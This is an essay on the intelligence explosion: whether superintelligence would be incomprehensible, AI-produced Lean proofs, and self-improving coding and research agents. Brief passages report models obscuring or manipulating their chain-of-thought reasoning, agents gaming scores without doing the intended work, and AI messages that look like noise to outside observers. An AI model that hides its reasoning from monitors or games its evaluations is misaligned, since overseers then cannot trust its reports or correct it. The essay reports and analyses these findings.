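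Software progress could continue even if the supply of hardware stopped growing. A company with a fixed but very large stock of chips would still get the full benefit of a new software design at that scale. But it could not expect software to keep improving at the historical rate, because growing budgets produced part of that rate. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. They suggest that researchers developed algorithms that would be useful at large scale because they knew compute was growing. With a fixed supply, researchers might have looked for another kind of improvement and found it. Because budgets grew throughout the period, the historical record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The answer affects whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research.

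## 1993 to 2026: whether a mind could be beyond human comprehension

Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, and Vinge added that people would then be unable to understand what was going on. "Beyond comprehension" can mean at least four things here:

- People cannot predict what the machine will choose.
- People cannot see how it works inside.
- People cannot follow its reasoning in the time they have.
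- People could never acquire its concepts, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher.

Unpredictability does not require intelligence, since nobody can predict a coin toss. Chess is a more useful example, and one Yudkowsky has often given. If you could predict exactly where a champion program would move, you could play as well as it does. Even if you can't, you can still predict that it will beat you, because you know its goal is to win.

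Minds with hidden workings are just as ordinary. You can often guess what an old friend will say, although nobody can explain in detail how the friend's brain arrives at it. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, knew how it worked because they had written it, but could not foresee its moves. Reasoning too long to follow is also plainly possible, since it takes only a fast thinker or a long argument. The serious dispute is about whether there are concepts that human minds could never acquire. Vinge's comparison with a dog and Chalmers's later one with a mouse suggest that there are.

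### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge's 1993 paper distinguishes two kinds of greater-than-human mind. The first, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind run at a higher speed. Vinge illustrated what speed alone could do by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of helpful advice that would also set him free.

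Vinge found it hard to describe strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind, so he offered a comparison. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might produce a different result.

The example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but it does not show that people lack one. Each generation of dogs starts from the same point, but people can write down what they learn and teach it to others, which let them produce calculus and quantum mechanics within a thousand years with much the same brains. The comparison cannot settle whether a still better kind of mind would have something that people lack, as dogs lack language, because that is the point in dispute.

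The two kinds might also be hard to tell apart from outside. A person who thought a million times faster, with a good library and somewhere to keep notes, would get through about 19,000 years of study in a week, several times the length of written history. The results might look like the work of a different kind of mind even if an ordinary person could have taken every step.

### Bostrom's predictions and Vinge's answer

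In 1998 Robin Hanson published comments on Vinge's idea on his website, with Vinge's replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued there that very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability are separate claims, and that the first two do not imply the third. He thought people could already foresee some things about a superintelligent civilisation. It would probably spread into space at a good fraction of the speed of light. If it contained competing agents, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. Since people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would largely determine what the world became.

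These are predictions of outcomes, like predicting that the chess program will win, and they can be right even if nobody could follow any of the decisions that led to the outcome. The argument from values also works only if the builders know which values they have given the machine, which has turned out to be difficult.

Hanson went further and argued that a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more moderate view plausible. He described a possible creature much like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Below its awareness, a vast society of simpler processes would correlate far more information than a brain can, but the part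 that made the final decisions might be no deeper than a human mind.

The inner workings of such a creature would be opaque and it would often surprise people, but they could understand its aims and discuss them with it. Vinge therefore conceded a good deal, but he still firmly maintained that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and would be harder to predict. This claim about forecasting does not require any concept that humans could never learn.

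### The universality argument

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines are compatible with the known laws of physics. He had real trouble with only one idea, that people would understand such machines no better than dogs understand people. His reason came from the theory of computation.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because if a formula is long enough, it can run out of states to count the open brackets. A Turing machine, which adds an unlimited tape to write on, can do this and much more. Aaronson pointed out that there is no similar step up from the Turing machine, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how long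 they take.

If human beings are above the threshold, they could follow anything a superintelligence could do, in what he called "extreme slow motion". He imagined a person who thinks ten thousand times faster than the rest of us. Going through one day of that person's thoughts at an ordinary pace would take about 27 years.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued more broadly that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can explain. He held that only a lack of speed or memory could stop a person from following an explanation, and that a computer can supply both. In his view, claiming that other minds could understand things we never could, whatever help we had, amounts to claiming that the world is not really explicable. He considered that no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

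Both arguments depend on the assumption that someone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, and his answers convince the people outside that he speaks the language. Searle argued from this that computers do not understand anything. Many philosophers reject his conclusion, often replying that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. But even if it does, the man does not. Similarly, a person who simulated a superintelligence by hand would not necessarily learn what it knew.

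Moravec estimated in 1998 that the brain performs 100 trillion calculations a second. A person doing one calculation a second would need about three million years to work through one second of that activity.

Deutsch's argument therefore depends on people being able to form any concept that an explanation requires, as well as on the universality of computers. His evidence for this ability is largely that people have come to understand stars, atoms and genes with brains that evolved for other purposes. These successes are impressive, but a record of what people have understood can't rule out concepts that nobody is able to form, because such concepts would never appear in it, even as failures.

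### A proof of a billion steps

Even if Deutsch is right that there is no absolute ceiling on human comprehension, limits of time and memory can matter just as much in practice. No one could comprehend a proof with a billion steps by reading it through, even if each step were easy. At one step a second, without sleep, reading it would take almost 32 years, and at eight hours a day it would take 95. A step near the end might also depend on one that the reader met decades earlier and has forgotten.

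Mathematicians deal with long arguments by dividing them up. Suppose the billion steps fall into a thousand chapters, each chapter into a thousand lemmas (intermediate results), and each lemma into a thousand steps. A reader can go through the list of chapters in 17 minutes, the lemmas of one chapter in another 17, and the steps of one lemma in 17 more. Any point in the proof is within an hour's reading, and the list of chapters may be enough to show why the theorem is true. A long proof can therefore be understandable if its parts have short summaries that make sense on their own.

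A theorem that is short to state may have no short proof. In a standard formal system for arithmetic, no program can take any theorem's statement and calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Some short theorems must therefore have extremely long proofs and no shorter ones in the same system. New axioms can sometimes shorten a proof enormously, but the enlarged system has the same problem with other statements.

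This limit also applies to a superintelligence. It has much more time and memory than a person, so it can follow more arguments, but its time and memory are still finite.

### Concepts closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the obstacle might instead be the kinds of concepts a mind can form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp some that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason why human minds should not also be closed to some things that another kind of mind could grasp.

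His main example was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asked how people could form a concept of that property. They can look inward, where they find experiences but no brain tissue, or examine the brain with their senses and instruments, where they find matter arranged in space and never need to posit experience to explain what they see. Neither method seems able to give them a concept of the property that links the two. McGinn concluded that humans probably cannot understand the link, though it is not miraculous and a different mind might find it simple.

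This answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural. McGinn held that the world is explicable, just not all of it to us, whereas Deutsch treats "explicable" and "explicable to us" as the same claim. But McGinn's own argument is weaker than it looks, because people have often reached concepts that neither their senses nor introspection supplied. Nobody can perceive or imagine a space with infinitely many dimensions, but physicists reached the concept through mathematics and routinely use it in quantum mechanics. Daniel Dennett raised a separate objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that a monkey that cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons cannot understand the question either. People understand the question of how brains produce experience well enough to argue about it, so their position is not much like the monkey's.

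Neither side has been able to test its view, because people cannot tell a concept that is closed to them from one they have not found yet. A superintelligence would make a test possible. Suppose it used some concept to make predictions that kept coming true, and tried for years to teach the concept to able people but always failed, although it succeeded in teaching them everything else. That would be fairly good evidence that the concept was closed to them. The evidence would be stronger if the same people grasped the concept at once after a change to their brains, as Vinge's remark about the rewired dog suggests they would.

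In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked what people inside and outside a rapidly accelerating society of artificial minds would observe. If the minds and their virtual surroundings all speed up together, the members notice no acceleration, but the outside world appears to them to slow down.

The outsiders see a strange transformation of matter into computers. For a time they can record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind, much as Aaronson described. Eventually their equipment can no longer record fast enough, and they can measure only crude quantities such as the heat the machines give off. Messages between the minds may not help them either, because an efficient sender removes every regularity that could make a message shorter, and the result looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

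Hutter's outsiders could lose track of such a society even if every member had a human mind. An observer who sees only incomprehensible activity therefore cannot conclude that the minds behind it have concepts he is unable to understand, because he may just be too slow to follow the activity or lack the code needed to interpret it.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Until recently these were all thought experiments. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Lean is a language in which an author writes out every definition and step so that a computer can check the proof. Mathematicians can then know that a theorem is true without following the reasoning, if they understand what the theorem says.

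That last condition can be surprisingly hard to meet. Xena, a blog about the use of Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which an expert spots at once. In about 38 cases, the code that came with OpenAI's papers did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

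Some statements take thousands of lines. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which are algebraic descriptions of symmetry. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved it in Lean, where the definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines. As of mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was the system's proof, since an error in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

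The same theorem shows that people relied on proofs they could not survey long before AI wrote any. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues recount in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, and that it fills thousands of journal pages. Understanding of the proof was divided among many people. While producing the Lean version, which runs to 43.1 million lines, Cureton and colleagues found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to take another route.

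### What mathematicians understand of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the proof's Lean code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without exploiting any loophole.

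Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

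For now, the proof is beyond comprehension in the sense that nobody has had time to follow it. Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is 60,000. At ten pages a day, one person could read it in a little over 16 years. Alpöge also expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary, so much of the difficulty may come from a hasty first draft rather than from the mathematics.

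An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), already outlines the argument, dividing it into 14 components and summarizing it in three stages. The first stage contains most of the difficulty. It shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout long stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second stage shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed that limit. The third uses a mirror symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the left as well, so all the zeros must lie on the line. A reader can follow this outline without being able to verify any of it, just as one can read the list of chapters in the billion-step proof.

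The concepts seem to be human ones too. The tools the guide lists for the first stage, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, are established parts of number theory, although the proof uses extraordinarily long chains of theta lifts. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. As far as mathematicians could tell in the first weeks, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the deep searches that Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov.

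An earlier result suggests that experts can catch up with an AI's proof. In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in a strip but doesn't require them to lie on the line. Human specialists had understood that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one of them called its implications "staggering". Mathematicians began working on the proof of the full hypothesis just as quickly. On 1 December, eleven days after it was announced, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

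Some philosophers object that an argument nobody can follow should not count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can in principle check it alone. Their view fits a remark by William Thurston, quoted in Boston Review, that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. They are right that Lean can certify a theorem without providing that understanding. But the certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true, whether or not the argument counts as a proof, and the quasi-Riemann case shows that a machine's proof can become intelligible after people have worked on it.

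Mathematicians may not have enough time for that work. In a lecture that McBurnett cites, Tao argued that they should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If an expert needed a month to digest each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the October release would take 60 years of expert work. Mathematicians could fall further behind with each release even if every paper were comprehensible.

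Mathematics is a favourable case for comprehension. A Lean proof consists of explicit steps under known rules, so a person can check any one of them. The models also learned mathematics from human writing, so it is not surprising that they reason with human concepts. A system that had developed its own concepts over many generations of redesign might be quite different, but nobody has observed one.

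### Reading the machine instead of its proofs

People can check Claude's proof line by line, but they can't inspect Claude itself that way. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the system, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs sometimes surprise the people who carry them out. Pachocki adds that as the systems surpass humans at more tasks, it also becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

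OpenAI has mainly examined its models' thinking by reading the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to train the model on how this working looks, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. According to Pachocki, this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any of it down.

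The loss matters more outside mathematics. Someone who distrusts Claude can run its Riemann proof through several independent checkers. A new drug has no such checker, but doctors can test it on volunteers before they prescribe it. People can neither verify nor try out some advice beforehand, such as a strategy for a single negotiation, so they have to rely on what they know about the system that gave it.

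## 2003 to 2026: programs that rewrite themselves

A machine that redesigns itself needs some way of telling that a new version is better before it hands over to it. People who try to check the machine have much the same difficulty. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, proposed a strict test in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program he described may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected score. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

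### How a Gödel machine works

1. The machine has a limited life, counted in steps of calculation. Its surroundings send it rewards, and its score at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on.
2. Its first program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs.
3. The program also contains axioms. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about the environment, the scoring rule and the program's own code.
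4. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. It stops when it has a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected score than leaving the program alone.
5. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its program alone, it keeps searching, so the value of that option includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that the present rewrite is better than keeping the current program therefore shows that it is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber called such a rewrite globally optimal because the machine never accepts a small improvement when it would have done better to wait. The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the original searcher, and assumes that the axioms are consistent.

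Some of these proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one part of the searcher and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either score exactly. Schmidhuber also imagined a machine with a 100-year life proving that it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

Most useful proofs would take far too long to find. The original searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If the language has ten instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, that program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If it needs a thousandth of a second to write its proof, the search takes roughly three billion years. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would find some short proofs early and use them to speed up the search.

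A faster proof search would not help where the axioms leave the answer open. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes code and receives an extra tool for testing that code. The tool may help or confuse the program, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. Nobody has axioms that would settle which, so somebody has to try it. Schmidhuber wrote that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people routinely test changes and adopt them without being able to prove them useful.

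### Whether a machine can trust its successor

Logic creates a separate problem. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove in some formal system *T*, and it is designing a successor that also uses *T*. It cannot check all of the successor's future actions, because the successor is meant to find actions that the first machine did not. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. To provide that guarantee, *T* would have to prove many statements of the form "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true".

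The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* can prove such a statement only when it can already prove *S* itself. The machine can therefore guarantee the successor's conclusions only where it could have reached them itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A machine can avoid this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system that *T* can prove sound, but the successor's own successor then needs an even weaker one.

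A machine could still build something more capable than itself if it accepted good evidence in place of proof. Schmidhuber allowed for this, since real hardware makes errors and a realistic machine would have to work with probabilities. But small risks add up over many generations. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of doing hidden damage, the chance that at least one of 100 rewrites does so is 63%.

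### The information objection

Another argument is that a program cannot get more out of itself than its authors put in. This can be stated exactly using algorithmic information, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million digits of π contain very little algorithmic information because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.

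If a program *p* reads an input *d* and produces an output *y*, then *p* and *d* together are a recipe for *y*. It follows that

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *d*) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant that stays the same for every program. A closed program has no input at all, not even random numbers. If it rewrites itself again and again, you can reconstruct any later version from the first version and the number of the round. Writing down that number takes about 30 bits for round one billion, so after a billion rounds the program contains at most about 30 bits more than it did at the start, the equivalent of four letters of text.

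This is a theorem, but it concerns how much information a program contains, which is the wrong measure of its ability. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. People want a chess program to find good moves within a few minutes, and a program can gain that ability without gaining information. DeepMind's AlphaZero showed this in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and a fixed learning method, saw no human games, and within 24 hours of playing against itself was stronger than any person. The rules already implied everything it learned, as axioms imply their theorems, but working it out still took computation.

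The objection is right about facts that the starting program does not imply. A closed program cannot work out how many people live in Lima, however long it runs. But working AI systems are not closed, because they learn from text that people wrote and receive test results, measurements and messages from users. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws a practical distinction between abilities that a model largely has already, which a better method can bring out, and abilities that require new knowledge from outside.

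### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, went further in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not even keep the animal alive. He also argued that most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. On this view, improving the brain alone cannot make a mind much more intelligent, because its surroundings will soon limit it. Chollet pointed out that people with the highest IQ scores seldom solve the great problems.

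Surroundings clearly matter, but so does the brain. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, around much the same words, books and tools as a child, and the chimpanzees never learned to talk. Nothing suggests that human brains already learn everything they could from their surroundings either. A language model also gets much of Chollet's external intelligence directly, since its training text includes more books than anyone could read in a lifetime.

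His argument is stronger against a program that works alone on a narrow set of tasks. It can improve only at what it can learn or be tested on in its environment, and the self-improving programs built since 2025 have all depended heavily on their tests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but replaced his proofs with experiments. Their program is a coding agent, a language model together with ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions and decides what it does next. The agent can rewrite only that code, so the language model stays the same.

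The process begins with an archive of one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks and, if the agent can still edit code, on 50 more. Every agent that works goes into the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

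After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of real faults in public software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test, Polyglot. The agents had written themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The changes also helped a newer language model, which solved 59.5% of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues put it inside the final code, compared with 19% inside the original code.

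In another version of the experiment, the first agent did all the editing. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. Keeping the weaker agents also mattered, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Without an archive, one bad change could harm every later agent.

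People still chose the tests, the language model and the rules for picking parents, and the system could not change any of them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains, and a rise of 30 points over 80 rounds is not evidence that the gains were accelerating.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind applied a similar method to its own business. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini, the company's language model, proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores each result. The best programs go into a database and become the starting points for more changes. The user typically supplies the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

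AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In addition, it made one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. This result was the closest to Good's idea, because a language model had helped to speed up the training of language models.

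The loop is real but weak. Even if each new model cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 models. AlphaEvolve also does not change its own search procedure, and a faster calculation shortens Gemini's training without making it more intelligent, unless Google uses the saved computing time for more training.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no second figure for training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings are growing. People still had to decide what to ask for, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve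 to valid solutions.

### Improving the part that makes improvements

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent followed human-written instructions for choosing its next feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. Each program contains an agent that does the task and an editor that can change both the agent and itself. The programs worked on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a robot. Over many rounds, the editors gave themselves a long-term memory and a record of which changes had worked.

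*Hyperagents* then tested whether the editors had learned anything general. The experimenters froze them and gave them 50 attempts to produce a program for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original editor had a median score of 0, while the evolved editors reached 0.63, so the skill of improving programs had carried over from one field to another. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the starting agent's answers, which was why that agent scored 0.

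The advantage of starting with an evolved editor shrank in longer runs. Over 200 rounds in which the editors could keep changing, runs that began with an evolved editor finished at 0.64 and runs that began from scratch finished at 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved editor saved time but may not have raised the level that the programs eventually reached.

Weco AI, a company that makes software for automated research, asked the same question about AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one research agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The second agent then works on a set of AI engineering problems with a fixed budget, so it can't raise its score just by spending more. The system keeps a rewrite only if the results improve on data the second agent has never seen.

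The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, one of which involved a weather-forecasting program unlike anything in the original problems. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which agents raised their scores without doing the intended work fell from 55% to 32%.

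One of the final agent's changes fixed a scoring script that had crashed whenever any test case failed. Part of the rise from 0.703 may therefore come from the repaired script instead of a better agent, though that would not explain the results on the outside tests.

Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. Seven rewrites are too few to establish a trend of diminishing returns, and two shorter lists of accepted rewrites from repeat runs do not settle the question either. More importantly, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, and it was never the agent that improved.

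Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they called an ignition test. They gave the job of rewriting to the best agent from the first half of the run and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The improved agent's final average was 0.780, and the engineers' agent's was 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that this could be luck, and more runs would have cost too much.

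### Whether improvement compounds

None of these experiments changed the language model's weights. MetaRSI-v1, built by Tan and colleagues, can change the weights, the training data and the surrounding code, and one of its components revises the order in which the system makes those changes. The system uses the model being improved for every role, so the gains cannot come from a stronger teacher.

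Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most informative comparison so far in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November review of the whole field. Starting from the same system, MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second period of improvement when it had revised its own method, and 4.9 points when it had not. Over five periods, it gained 26.2 points with revision and 20.7 without. Revising the method therefore made the system better at improving, as Good's argument requires, but the gains still got smaller from one period to the next in both cases.

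A test score has a maximum, so gains must eventually slow, and a system might keep improving in ways the test can't measure. The comparison also leaves out the cost of revising the method, which Liu and colleagues say was counted separately. But the results so far are closer to a pattern of shrinking gains than to one of accelerating growth.

Liu and colleagues mainly conclude that a stronger agent is not necessarily a stronger improver. An agent's own score can poorly predict how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. To show that improvement compounds, an experimenter would have to compare old and new improvers from the same starting point, with the same resources, over many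 generations. Even then, a larger gain in one generation would not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. Liu and colleagues treat whether improvement compounds as an open question.

### What the "self" is

The critic Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is a few files of code wrapped around a model that another company trained. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the model that runs it rather than editing itself, and this loop depends on Google's engineers and data centres. If the "self" is an entire AI company, including its staff, chips and customers, it has been improving itself for years. A claim of self-improvement therefore means little unless we know what counts as the "self" and what help comes from outside.

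Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also compared a closed loop to a microphone too near its own loudspeaker, feeding back until only noise is left. He argued that copies of one model are too alike and that improvement needs varied input. The experiments partly support him, since the Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without its archive of different agents. But they also show that a program can produce useful variety from a single model if something outside the loop identifies which variants are better.

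Only some fields have that outside check. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields, and in 53 of them a computer could judge success by running a test or a simulation, or by trying to reproduce a known result. They found none in history, philosophy or economics. The count shows where people have built such systems, which depends partly on cost, so it does not prove that they are impossible in other fields.

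AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can time a calculation to check whether it got faster, but scoring the choice of a research question is much harder. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but they continued with approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

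## 2010 to 2025: the philosophers' arguments for and against

The published experiments in recursive self-improvement have covered too few rounds to show where the process would end. Philosophers tried to settle that question by argument well before the experiments began. In 2010 David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated Good's paragraph as an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

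### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
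3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which allows for obstacles such as wars and bans. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timescale is far longer than Vinge's. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

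Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and that we would not notice, because observers exist only on planets where it succeeded. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this objection.

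Chalmers's second premise depends on there being an extendible method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the standard way of making a mind, is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Neither is whole brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can improve the program or the learning rule and run it for longer. Machine learning has since proved extendible, so the second premise looks like the safest of the three.

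### More intelligence, more ability to design

The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ machine, AI₁, is 10% more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, then it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than any AI₀ could design. AI₁ can therefore make an AI₂ that is 10% more intelligent than itself, AI₂ can make an AI₃, and so on.

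The proportionality thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ means a hundred times the starting level, gains of 10% per generation reach it in 49 generations. That takes about half a century at a year per generation, or about four years at a month per generation. A critic therefore has to show that proportionality fails early, not just that it must fail eventually.

If the argument is about improvement in a single skill, such as programming, it also needs a link between that skill and the abilities people care about, because an explosion in one skill would not necessarily improve every other skill. Chalmers thought the link was more plausible for science than for happiness, and regarded the strength of such links as an open question.

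### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow on purpose. If it covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the claim "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" would be trivially true.

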